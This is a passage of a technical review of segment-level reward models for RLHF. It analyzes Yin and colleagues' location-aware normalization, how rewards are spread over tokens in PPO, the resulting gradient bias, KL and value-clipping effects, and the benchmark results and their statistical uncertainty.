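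| Token rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Whole-response model scoring sentences | 76.5% | 59.5% |
| Sentence model scoring only the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |

The lead over whole-response rewards nearly vanishes after the correction for length. The whole-response model failed again when it had to score sentences, but less badly than in Yin and colleagues' test, where the policy ended up below its starting point. The failure was probably milder because each sentence's reward was the difference between successive scores. The rewards after any point then add up to the final score minus an earlier one. That earlier score acts as a baseline, which adds noise to the updates without changing their average direction. Yin and colleagues describe no such subtraction, and adding up the raw scores gives the policy a different goal.

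The evidence for the learned weights is mixed and is not a firm basis for choosing an aggregation function, because the ranking depends on the end-of-sentence marker. When Qiu and colleagues averaged the plain scores $u_j$ instead, much as Yin and colleagues do, RewardBench accuracy was 78.1%, about the same as for a whole-response model, and the resulting policy won only 40.1% of comparisons with the full method. But when they repeated the test without the marker, plain averaging beat whole-response rewards in 57.6% of comparisons, while the full method beat them in only 54.9%. After correction for length, the win rates were 49.8% for plain averaging and 52.2% for the full method.

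### Predicting the final score at every token

Nikulkov leaves the whole-response loss in place and adds a rule for what the scores before the end should mean. In temporally coherent reward modeling, the score after each token should predict the final score. If $u_t$ is now the score after token $t$, the two extra loss terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ahead}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \big(u_t - \mathrm{sg}[u_T]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \big(u_{t-1} - \mathrm{sg}[u_t]\big)^2$$

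The symbol sg (stop-gradient) marks a fixed target, so training moves the earlier score toward the later one. The lookahead term has weight 0.01 and the smoothness term has weight 0.1. Ideally, both terms lead to the same solution, in which $u_t$ is the expected final score given the text so far. Value models in PPO learn from the same two kinds of target, so this reward model can also serve as a value model.

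Many different segment rewards can fit the same preferences between whole responses. The added loss terms choose among them by crediting each segment with the change it makes to the expected verdict. These terms add no new information about which segment people liked.

Accuracy on complete responses hardly changed, while accuracy on the first halves rose for all seven base models. Four of them show the range:

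| Base model | Complete: ordinary | Complete: coherent | First half: ordinary | First half: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |

A competing method that derives token rewards from a DPO-trained model reached 74% to 80% on first halves but lost 6 to 11 points on complete responses.

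In one example, the model lists Fibonacci numbers and writes 10 where 8 belongs. The coherent score falls sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as correct numbers follow. In another, the model answers a question about Italy's capital with "Rome, also known as The Eternal City". The score drops when the addition begins and partly recovers once it turns out to be true. "The Eternal City" is thus rewarded mainly for not being a mistake. Nikulkov acknowledges that these scores measure the expected outcome, not the quality of the text so far. If models usually recover from a certain error, that error lowers the score only slightly.

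The predictions are also approximate. Their errors correlate with the scores, which would not happen if the predictions were exact expectations, and the score often jumps at the end token, so part of the credit is still assigned late. In PPO, using one frozen model for both rewards and values cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%. However, Nikulkov gave the reward only at the end of the response and left the use of token-level changes as PPO rewards for future work.

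ProcessBench, which tests the ability to find errors in mathematical solutions, gives the clearest measure of whether such scores locate mistakes. The method scored 44.9 when trained on mathematical solutions labeled by whether the final answer was right, while the best earlier method using only such labels scored 43.2. When trained on general preferences between whole responses, the same method scored 23.7, so it learned much less from them about where a calculation goes wrong.

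## How does a segment reward become a training signal for each token in PPO?

A segment-level reward model gives one score to a phrase of perhaps 15 tokens, but PPO needs an advantage for each token. Yin and colleagues get from one to the other in five steps:

1. The frozen starting model cuts the policy's response into segments, and the reward model scores each one.
2. A location-aware normalizer rescales each score, using a mean and a standard deviation that depend on where the segment stands in the response.
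3. Interpolation spreads the rescaled score over the segment's tokens.
4. PPO subtracts the KL penalty at every token.
5. Generalized advantage estimation turns the token rewards into advantages.

When several reward models score the response, as in Fine-Grained RLHF, the weighted sum of their scores replaces the single score. The last two steps are ordinary PPO, but the second and third are new and can strongly affect results. On AlpacaEval, segment rewards with poor normalization did worse than a single reward for the whole response.

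### Why greetings get punished

The zero point of a Bradley–Terry reward is arbitrary, and its spread varies from one reward model to another. PPO code therefore usually rescales the reward with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the rewards on a calibration data set:

$$r \leftarrow \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

GRPO instead computes the mean and standard deviation over a group of responses to the same prompt. One mean is enough for whole-response rewards because every score is for a finished response.

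Segment scores are less uniform. In their data, Yin and colleagues found that responses tend to open with greetings and similar phrases, which have little to do with the question and get low rewards. If PPO subtracts the mean score of all segments from these rewards, the results are strongly negative, and the policy learns to leave the phrases out. They call the resulting model an "impolite LM".

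A good value model doesn't solve this. It learns to predict a low reward at the start of a response, but PPO subtracts the same prediction whatever the policy writes next. If a greeting earns −1.25 and going straight to the answer earns 0, the greeting still scores 1.25 lower after the subtraction.

### A mean and standard deviation for each position

For segment $j$ of a response with $L$ segments, the position is $p = j/L$, so the last segment always has $p = 1$. Yin and colleagues model the mean and standard deviation as straight lines in the logarithm of $p$:

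$$\text{Mean}(p) = w_\mu \ln p + b_\mu, \qquad \text{Std}(p) = w_\sigma \ln p + b_\sigma$$

To find the four coefficients, they scored all the segments in 60,000 examples sampled from the preference data, calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores at each value of $p$, and fitted the two lines. Every response has a segment at $p = 1$ but very few have one at $p = 7/23$, so the estimates at rare positions are noisy. Each position still supplies one point to the fit, which is presumably why they used Huber regression, which gives outliers less influence.

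Because the formula uses the logarithm of $p$, the mean changes as much between $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.2$ as it does between 0.5 and 1. It therefore changes fastest near the beginning of a response, where the greetings are. At $p = 1$ the logarithm is 0, and the formula gives the statistics for the ends of responses, the same ones that ordinary RLHF uses.

Here is an example with invented coefficients, $\text{Mean}(p) = 1.0 + 0.5\ln p$ and $\text{Std}(p) = 0.8 + 0.1 \ln p$. A greeting is the first of ten segments and has a raw reward of 0. At $p = 0.1$ the mean is −0.1513 and the standard deviation is 0.5697, so the normalized reward is

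$$\frac{0 + 0.1513}{0.5697} \approx 0.27$$

End-of-response statistics would give $(0 - 1.0)/0.8 = -1.25$. Two later segments show how the difference shrinks:

| Segment | Raw reward | End-of-response statistics | Location-aware normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (greeting) | 0.0 | −1.25 | +0.27 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.7 | −0.38 | +0.06 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The location-aware normalizer removes the fixed penalty for having an opening, but it still favors better openings over greetings. An informative first segment with a raw reward of 0.5 would score 0.63 higher than the greeting under end-of-response statistics and 0.88 higher under location-aware statistics, because the standard deviation is smaller at the start.

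Measuring position relative to the final length has the odd effect of making a segment's normalized reward depend on how many segments follow it. If the same response runs to 20 segments instead of ten, the greeting moves from $p = 0.1$ to $p = 0.05$, and its normalized reward rises from 0.27 to about 1.0. Its raw score doesn't change, because the reward model processes text from left to right. Whenever early segments score lower than late ones, lengthening a response raises the normalized rewards of everything already written.

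Yin and colleagues compared their normalizer with three simpler ones on Phi-3-mini. Besides AlpacaEval, they used Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult requests on which a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 dialogues with scores out of 10.

| Normalization | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
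| None | 19.64% | 2,446 | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| One mean for all segments | 17.34% | 2,420 | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Statistics of last segments | 20.30% | 2,551 | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Location-aware | 31.05% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 7.65 |

On AlpacaEval, the three simpler choices all scored close to the starting model's 18.89%, with one mean for all segments scoring slightly below it. All three fell well short of the 27.05% for whole-response PPO, but the gap is much smaller on Arena-Hard. Their ranking changes from one test to the next, so the differences among them are probably noise.

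It is harder to explain why the poorly normalized policies wrote more. With one mean for all segments, late segments tend to score above it, so the policy gains reward by continuing past the opening. But when the statistics of last segments are used to normalize every reward, late rewards should average close to zero, and those answers were the longest. The explanation based on greetings therefore covers only part of the table's results. The ablation also changes the mean and the standard deviation together, so it is unclear which correction matters.

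### Where the reward goes within a segment

Wu and colleagues put the whole reward on the segment's last token. Yin and colleagues divide it equally among the segment's tokens. They also test a version that gives every token the full reward.

Suppose a response has a segment of four tokens with a reward of 0.8, followed by a segment of two tokens with a reward of −0.6. With no discounting, no KL penalty, $\lambda = 1$ and a value model that always predicts zero, each token's advantage equals its return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token on:

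| Placement | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token: rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Last token: returns | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Even split: rewards | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Even split: returns | 0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Repetition: rewards | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
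| Repetition: returns | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

The first token's return is the total reward for the response. This total is 0.2 whether each segment's reward is placed on its last token or split evenly across its tokens. It is 2.0 if the reward is repeated on every token, because repetition multiplies each segment's reward by its number of tokens. A policy trained with repetition therefore gains more from a long good segment than from a short one, and loses more from a long bad one.

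Last-token placement looks like the cleanest of the three in this table, since it gives all tokens in a segment the same return. But when $\lambda$ is below 1 (it is usually 0.95), splitting the reward evenly gives early tokens a stronger signal and makes their advantage estimates depend less on the value model. In a segment of 20 tokens, about the longest that Yin and colleagues describe, a reward on the last token reaches the first with a weight of $0.95^{19} \approx 0.38$. If the reward is split evenly, the 20 shares reach the first token with an average weight of 0.64.

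These are the results of the placement ablation, again on Phi-3-mini:

| Placement | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | AlpacaEval (uncorrected) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard | Tokens per answer (Arena-Hard) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 25.98% | 34.53% | 2,666 | 39.1% | 675 | 7.45 |
| Even split | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 | 7.65 |
| Repetition | 26.34% | 23.48% | 1,795 | 23.0% | 512 | 7.42 |

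Last-token placement and the even split have the same uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval, and the even split leads only after the correction for length. Last-token placement wins by five points on Arena-Hard, where win rates are not corrected for length. Its answers were longer than the even split's on both benchmarks, by 14% on Arena-Hard and 18% on AlpacaEval. The even split scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, which also has no length correction. The uncorrected results are therefore mixed, and the case for the even split is strongest if the judge models were rewarding length. The evidence against repetition is clearer, because that method left the model below its starting point of 25.1% on Arena-Hard.

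Yin and colleagues attribute the lengths to very negative segment rewards, which they found in the long responses sampled during training. They say that the zeros on the other tokens dilute these penalties under last-token placement and that repetition amplifies them. The claim about repetition makes sense, because repetition changes the total reward. Dilution needs more argument. A response has the same total reward under last-token placement as under the even split, so the zeros cannot dilute the objective. Any dilution has to happen in the advantage estimates, for example because a penalty 20 tokens away loses most of its weight when $\lambda$ is 0.95.

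Many PPO implementations also whiten the advantages. Lambert's *Lecture 4* describes this as rescaling them to a mean of zero and a variance of one within each batch. Whitening would cancel the larger overall scale of repeated rewards, but long segments would still get extra weight, and the KL penalty would still be weighed against much larger rewards.

### What the even split leaves out

In the table of returns, token 4 completes a good segment. Its return is −0.4 under the even split and +0.2 under last-token placement. The 0.6 difference is the part of the segment's reward that the even split assigns to tokens 1 to 3. Token 4 contributed to that part too, because the segment's score depends on all four tokens, but under the even split its return includes only a quarter of the segment's reward.

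Leaving out earlier rewards is normal in policy-gradient methods, so it is worth checking whether anything is wrong here. Let $R$ be the reward of a segment with $n$ tokens. The gradient of its expected value is

$$g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\Big]$$

Under the even split, token $i$ has $n - i + 1$ shares ahead of it, counting its own, so PPO estimates

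$$g_{\text{split}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{n-i+1}{n}\, R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)\Big]$$

An algorithm can normally drop past rewards because the current token can't affect them. They are fixed once the state $s_i$ is known, and anything fixed by the state averages out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the short proof. For any function $b(s)$ of the state,

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

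With an even split, the state doesn't determine the shares on earlier tokens. The reward model computes $R$ after the segment is complete, so the share on token 1 depends on token 4. The proof therefore doesn't apply, and the gradient is biased because the missing terms don't average to zero.

With an even split, the tokens in a four-token segment are credited with 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 of the segment's reward. These weights are all positive, so if tokens affected only their own segment's reward, each token's average update would still have the right direction, and the policy would just learn more slowly at later tokens. The direction can be wrong when a token also affects something that counts in full, such as the rewards of later segments. Suppose one choice for the last token raises its own segment's reward by 0.8 and lowers the rewards of later segments by 0.3. The choice is worth +0.5,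 but the even split values it at $0.2 - 0.3 = -0.1$, so training makes it less probable. The KL penalty causes the same distortion, because it counts in full for each token while the segment's reward may count only in part.

Entropy-based segments probably reduce the problem. They begin where the starting model is uncertain, so the most uncertain choice tends to be the first token, which has full weight. The model has little to learn from a token that is almost certain. But with an entropy cutoff of 1.75, there can still be several plausible continuations in the middle of a segment. Fixed-length segments would not reduce the problem in this way.

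A value model can't repair the bias. With $\lambda = 1$, it subtracts a function of the state, which the proof shows doesn't change the expected gradient. With a lower $\lambda$, the advantage also contains the value model's prediction after the current token, which depends on that token. But the value model learns to predict the shares still to come, so even a perfect one would reproduce the weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Real value models also add errors, and in *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) blame inaccurate value models for PPO's poor token-level advantages in reasoning tasks.

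Put another way, the even split subtracts a baseline that depends on the current token. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) shows that such a baseline can bias the gradient, because it can't be factored out of the sum over actions. According to *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the algorithm then has to calculate the lost term separately and add it back, which the even split doesn't do.

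Because the normalizer depends on length, continuing a response raises the normalized rewards of its earlier segments. A token near the end gets no credit for this increase, since those rewards come before it. Only early tokens that commit the policy to a long answer, such as "Here are twelve ways", can get that credit. In this one case, the missing credit may help by weakening the incentive to lengthen responses.

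### Ways to avoid the missing credit

The simplest remedy is to leave the reward on the last token and stop it from fading within the segment. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, change generalized advantage estimation in this way:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t \hat A_{t+1}, \qquad \lambda_t = \begin{cases} \lambda & \text{if a new segment starts at } t+1 \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

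One method gives every token in a segment the segment's reward at full weight and reduces the weight only of rewards from later segments. It was designed for math problems where the only reward is for a correct final answer. The rationale is that each token's value prediction adds an error, so using fewer predictions should reduce the total error. A proven upper bound on the bias falls as segments get longer, assuming that segments are equal in length and that value errors may grow exponentially with distance from the end.

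In their experiments on Qwen3-8B, this rule averaged 40.98% on four sets of competition problems, compared with 38.76% for PPO with $\lambda = 1$ and 38.89% for PPO with a $\lambda$ that depends on response length. The gain is modest, and their experiments didn't use a segment-level reward model. But the change takes one line of code and would give Yin and colleagues most of what they wanted from the even split without its bias.

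The macro actions of Chai and colleagues have a similar effect. All tokens in a macro action share one advantage, so it makes no difference where in the macro action the reward is placed. However, this method has a related flaw because its baseline averages value predictions, most of which come after the macro action's first token and depend on it.

*SHAPE* (2026) also gives all tokens in a segment the same advantage, then multiplies it by a weight that is higher for tokens with more entropy than the rest of the segment. A shared advantage affects each token once, whereas a reward repeated on every token adds up in the returns of all earlier tokens. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) adjusts the rewards instead. Each token gets the reward of its reasoning step, plus or minus an amount that depends on the token's estimated influence on the score. The step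 reward, which is the same for every token in the step, is included for stability because the influence estimates are noisy.

Dense rewards can also avoid the bias if each one depends only on text that already exists. *R3HF* (2024) scores the response after every token and uses the change in score as that token's reward, so the rewards add up to the whole-response score. This works only if scores in the middle of a phrase are meaningful, which Yin and colleagues doubt. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies the same idea to conversation turns. It places each turn's reward on the turn's last token, and the final turn receives the outcome minus the credit already given.

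*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the reward for a whole response among its tokens in proportion to the attention each receives in the reward model's last layer. The paper presents a proof that this is potential-based shaping and so leaves the best policy unchanged. But the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the text so far, and the paper's potential includes the reward of the finished response. The text so far would determine the rest of the response if the policy always chose its most probable token. PPO instead samples tokens at random, and the likely endings change as the policy learns, so the proof doesn't cover ordinary training.

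Chan and colleagues' method normally leaves part of the reward at the end of the response. This limits the bias, because every token then gets at least that part in full. Similarly, keeping half of a segment's reward on its last token would guarantee each token more than half of the proper credit. Chan and colleagues also report strong results when they redistribute the entire reward, so this kind of bias doesn't necessarily ruin training.

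### Trained on averages, used as sums

Yin and colleagues train the reward model on the average of a response's segment rewards, but PPO maximizes their sum. The policy can therefore gain by writing more segments when their average reward is positive, and by stopping early when it is negative.

This problem also occurs in other reinforcement learning settings. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) trained agents to copy expert behavior in small grid worlds, such as walking to a goal. When rewards were always positive, agents tended to keep moving and collecting rewards instead of finishing. Always-negative rewards made them end the episode as fast as possible, even by failing. Rewards that could take either sign worked better. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) also warns that a bonus at every step can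 favor longer episodes.

Location-aware normalization deals with much of this by centering the rewards. A segment that is average for its position in the calibration data earns about zero, so adding it barely changes the total reward. Adding a segment therefore raises the total only if the segment scores above the average for the calibration responses, many of which are the rejected responses in preference pairs. This threshold is a sensible default, but the preference data don't show that it is the right one.

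The threshold also stays fixed while the policy improves. Suppose the policy's segments have an average reward of 0 at the start of training and 0.3 later. At the start, responses of 20 and 25 segments both get a total reward of 0 on average. Later they get 6 and 7.5, so the incentive to write more grows as the policy gets better at the task or at exploiting the reward model. Recomputing the mean from the policy's recent responses would raise the threshold, but the reward function would then change during training.

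The mismatch between training the reward model on averages and adding up its rewards in PPO seems to have had a mild effect on answer length for segments. After PPO with segment rewards, AlpacaEval answers averaged 2,257 characters, 4% more than with a whole-response reward, which has no such mismatch. The token-level version has the same mismatch but produced shorter answers of 1,940 characters, so other factors clearly affect length too.

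The training signal also depends on how PPO is implemented. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that PPO often averages the loss over a response's tokens. It argues that with one final reward and $\lambda$ below 1, this favors short responses when the reward is positive and long ones when it is negative, because the final reward reaches only the last stretch of the text and its average effect per token shrinks as the response grows. If similar rewards arrive after every segment, the average hardly changes with length, and the bias toward short or long responses largely disappears. The argument is about the size of the loss, which is only a rough guide to what PPO will learn.

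Training the reward model on sums would remove the mismatch. Adding a constant to every segment reward would change the predicted preference whenever the two responses had different numbers of segments, so the data would determine how much reward an extra segment adds. But the reward model would also learn any preference the annotators had for long answers. Dividing the rewards by $L$ during PPO would match the averages instead, but a single excellent sentence would then score higher than a complete answer with one weaker part.

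A reward with the right total may still be hard to use token by token. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025), which derives its reward from the fine-tuned model, tried a token-wise version and ran into "length degeneration".

### The KL penalty and value clipping

The KL penalty needs no interpolation because it already has a separate value for each token. Yin and colleagues subtract it after normalizing the reward. If they subtracted it first, normalization would also rescale the penalty, making its strength vary with position.

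They kept the default of $\beta = 0.01$ for both segment and whole-response rewards. If a token has become twice as probable as under the starting model, its penalty is $0.01 \times \ln 2 \approx 0.007$, which is almost negligible compared with the 0.2 reward each token receives in the four-token segment above. With the $\beta$ of 0.3 that Wu and colleagues used for question answering, the penalty would be 0.21, enough to cancel that reward.

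The same $\beta$ also restrains the policy less with segment rewards than with a whole-response reward. After normalization, a whole-response reward has a standard deviation of about 1. The sum of 20 independent segment rewards, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of about 4.5, and it would be larger if good segments tended to occur together. Whitening doesn't correct this because it rescales rewards and penalties alike. Part of any difference between segment and whole-response training could therefore arise because the segment-trained policy was freer to move away from its starting point.

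Larger totals can also take the value model longer to learn, because PPO often limits its updates. As Lambert explains, the code computes the value model's squared error twice, once with its new prediction and once with a copy clipped to within $\varepsilon$ of the prediction it made when the policy wrote the response. It then uses the larger error. If the old prediction is 1.0, the target is 3.0 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, the clipped error is larger once the new prediction passes 1.25. That error no longer changes with the prediction, so it stops moving the prediction toward 3.0 until the next batch of responses. At about 0.25 per batch, the full correction of 2.0 takes about eight batches.

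The limit $\varepsilon$ prevents sudden jumps in the value model's predictions, but it is measured in units of reward. If segment rewards produce returns several times larger, a fixed $\varepsilon$ makes the value model take longer to fit them. Yin and colleagues kept the default of 0.2 for whole-response rewards and used 0.25 for segment and token rewards. This 25% increase is small compared with how much the returns could grow.

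## Do segment rewards make better chat models?

In experiments by Yin and colleagues, policies trained with entropy-based segment rewards scored higher than policies trained with whole-response or token rewards for all three starting models and on all three benchmarks. However, some of the leads are small, and Yin and colleagues report only one score for each policy.

### Setup

Yin and colleagues trained the reward models on preference-700K, a collection of public preference data sets that includes Anthropic's HH-RLHF. For PPO, they took only the prompts from UltraFeedback, and the policy generated one response to each. They made two passes through the prompts for the Phi models and one for Llama.

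The three starting models were Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.1-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters each, and Llama 3 8B. Phi-3-mini had already gone through DPO, while the other two had received only supervised training. Each policy's reward model and value model started from the same model as the policy, so the reward model was never larger than the policy it trained.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers on AlpacaEval, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, GPT-4o compared the answers with those of a March 2023 version of GPT-4. There was no human evaluation.

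### Results on Phi-3-mini

Yin and colleagues compared all four kinds of reward only on Phi-3-mini:

| Rewards in PPO | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | AlpacaEval (uncorrected) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard | Tokens per answer (Arena-Hard) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.89% | 14.41% | 1,473 | 25.1% | 490 | 7.33 |
| Whole response | 27.05% | 29.07% | 2,164 | 31.3% | 623 | 7.46 |
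| Sentence | 25.56% | 32.92% | 2,626 | 32.8% | 671 | 7.51 |
| Token | 27.82% | 26.46% | 1,940 | 27.2% | 533 | 7.58 |
| Segment | 31.05% | 34.53% | 2,257 | 34.0% | 593 | 7.65 |

Most of the improvement comes from PPO itself. PPO with whole-response rewards added about 8 points to the length-corrected AlpacaEval score, and switching to segment rewards added another 4. On Arena-Hard, the corresponding gains were 6.2 and 2.7 points.

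Yin and colleagues conclude from this table that finer rewards do not help in general, because neither sentence nor token rewards consistently improved on whole-response rewards. But each did worse than whole-response rewards on only one of the three main measures. With sentence rewards, scores were 1.5 points lower on length-corrected AlpacaEval but higher on Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. With token rewards, they were 4.1 points lower on Arena-Hard but higher on the other two.

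Answer length could explain much of this. Sentence rewards produced the longest answers of the four and did worst on the measure that corrects for length. Token rewards produced the shortest answers and did worst on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length.

### Token rewards on the other two models

| Starting model | Rewards in PPO | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) | AlpacaEval (uncorrected) | Characters per answer | Arena-Hard | Tokens per answer (Arena-Hard) | MT-Bench |
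|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.1-mini | None | 14.93% | 10.19% | 1,271 | 14.5% | 476 | 7.00 |
| | Whole response | 19.39% | 14.78% | 1,542 | 19.5% | 524 | 7.26 |
| | Token | 22.48% | 19.25% | 1,687 | 23.2% | 525 | 7.43 |
| | Segment | 26.19% | 23.85% | 1,795 | 28.5% | 585 | 7.49 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 16.31% | 9.50% | 1,221 | 10.4% | 469 | 6.82 |
| | Whole response | 21.20% | 20.99% | 2,218 | 18.7% | 513 | 7.11 |
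| | Token | 23.84% | 20.87% | 1,744 | 26.0% | 622 | 7.13 |
| | Segment | 25.11% | 28.57% | 2,264 | 30.4% | 616 | 7.15 |

On these two models, token rewards beat whole-response rewards on all three main measures, so the weak result on Arena-Hard is specific to Phi-3-mini. Token rewards account for 40% to 70% of segment rewards' lead over whole-response rewards on length-corrected AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from giving rewards throughout the response, and a smaller part from the choice of segments. The hybrid tests on Phi-3-mini also suggest this, since the segment model brought no gain when it gave its reward only at the end.

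*DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong et al., 2025) found a clearer benefit from token rewards. Its method derives a reward for each token from a DPO-trained model, then runs PPO with those rewards. This beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. Yin and colleagues did not test this method. Their token baseline is their own method with the entropy cutoff set to 0, so their results don't show that segments beat the best token rewards available.

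*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) analyzes a learner that receives feedback at the end of each segment of a task. In theory, dividing the task into more segments helps greatly when the feedback is a yes or no, but hardly at all when it is the sum of the rewards in the segment. A segment reward model outputs a number, which is closer to the second case. But PPO also has to train a value model, and earlier rewards could make that easier.

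### Are the answers better or just longer?

Yin and colleagues argue that segment rewards improve the answers without making them much longer. This holds for Phi-3-mini, where the segment version's answers were 4% longer than the whole-response version's on AlpacaEval and 5% shorter on Arena-Hard. But for Phi-3.1-mini, the segment version's answers were 16% longer on AlpacaEval and 12% longer on Arena-Hard.

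With Llama, the segment version's answers were only 2% longer on AlpacaEval but 20% longer on Arena-Hard, where it had its largest lead, 11.7 points. Length may explain part of that lead, but it doesn't explain the segment version's 4.4-point lead over the token version on the same benchmark, because the token version's answers were slightly longer. On AlpacaEval, length does explain most of the segment version's lead over the token version, which fell from 7.7 points to 1.3 after correcting for length.

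The correction removes only the effect of length. A judge model can still be too generous to answers that sound thorough, and some of the answers Yin and colleagues published sound thorough but don't fully meet the request. When asked for an introduction to *Financial Markets and Institutions* by Frederic Mishkin, the segment-trained model wrote six fluent paragraphs about a different Mishkin book, *The Economics of Money, Banking, and Financial Markets*. When asked for a quick breakfast with at least 30 grams of protein, it suggested egg muffins that bake for 20 to 25 minutes and never gave the amount of protein. Yin and colleagues don't report how the judges scored these answers, but people checking facts and instructions would probably have marked them down.

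### An unexpected gain in mathematics

RLHF sometimes makes a model worse at tasks outside its training, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. To check for it, Yin and colleagues ran the Phi-3-mini policies on six standard tests. The averages barely changed, but three of the tests did:

| Rewards in PPO | School mathematics (GSM8K) | School science (ARC) | Pronoun puzzles (Winograd) | Average of six tests |
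|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 81.6% | 64.8% | 74.5% | 70.8% |
| Whole response | 77.8% | 64.8% | 74.4% | 70.3% |
| Sentence | 84.1% | 63.4% | 72.9% | 70.7% |
| Token | 87.3% | 62.7% | 71.4% | 70.9% |
| Segment | 86.7% | 62.7% | 72.1% | 71.0% |

Whole-response rewards lowered the mathematics score by about 4 points, while segment rewards raised it by 5. This 9-point gap is larger than any difference between the two on the Phi-3-mini chat benchmarks. Using the segment reward model only at the end of the response also lowered the score, to 78.6%. Token rewards did as well as segment rewards, so the timing of the rewards seems to matter more here than the size of the pieces.

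Yin and colleagues don't discuss the mathematics result, which could reflect better reasoning or only a change in how the model writes out its work. The PPO prompts were general chat requests, so the result doesn't show the effect of training on mathematics. The paper lists mathematics and programming as future work, along with larger models and other algorithms. Scores on science questions and pronoun puzzles fell slightly with all three finer rewards, although the average stayed stable.

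### How much could be chance?

AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the gap between two such rates has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the 4-point lead on Phi-3-mini is less than two standard errors. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so its standard error is larger, and the 2.7-point lead there is less than one standard error. Treating the results as independent probably overstates the uncertainty, because all the policies answered the same prompts.

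The other models provide stronger evidence. With them, segment rewards beat whole-response rewards on Arena-Hard by 9.0 and 11.7 points, both more than three standard errors. On length-corrected AlpacaEval, averaged over the three models, segment rewards beat whole-response rewards by 4.9 points and token rewards by 2.7, with a standard error of about 1.3. The choice of prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the advantage over whole-response rewards, but the advantage over token rewards is less certain.

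These calculations don't account for variation between training runs. Two PPO runs with identical settings can produce different policies if the random samples differ, and a single run of each method doesn't show how large that difference is. The figures here come from the January 2025 preprint, which reports no repeated runs or error bars. Yin and colleagues published the work later that year in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*. The abstract still describes the method as performing "competitively", a more modest claim than a reader might draw from the tables.

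Yin and colleagues write that they tuned the baselines enough for a fair comparison, but they don't list the settings they tried. For their own method, they compared several normalizers, reward placements and entropy cutoffs on the same benchmarks used for the main results. If those comparisons guided the final settings, the segment scores are probably a little too high, because picking the best of several runs partly selects for luck. The choice of normalizer alone changed the AlpacaEval score by more than 10 points, far more than the segment version's lead.

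All versions also used the same KL coefficient, which restrains a policy less when the policy receives a reward for every segment. Yin and colleagues don't report how far each policy moved from its starting model. Whole-response training with a weaker KL penalty might have narrowed the gap, or it might have led the policy to exploit the reward model.

### Replication and use since 2025

No one appears to have independently replicated these results. The closest thing to a replication is Qiu and colleagues' experiment with sentence rewards, which lost most of their lead over whole-response rewards after correction for length. The experiment used a different reward model and different segment boundaries, so it is weak evidence against entropy-based segments.

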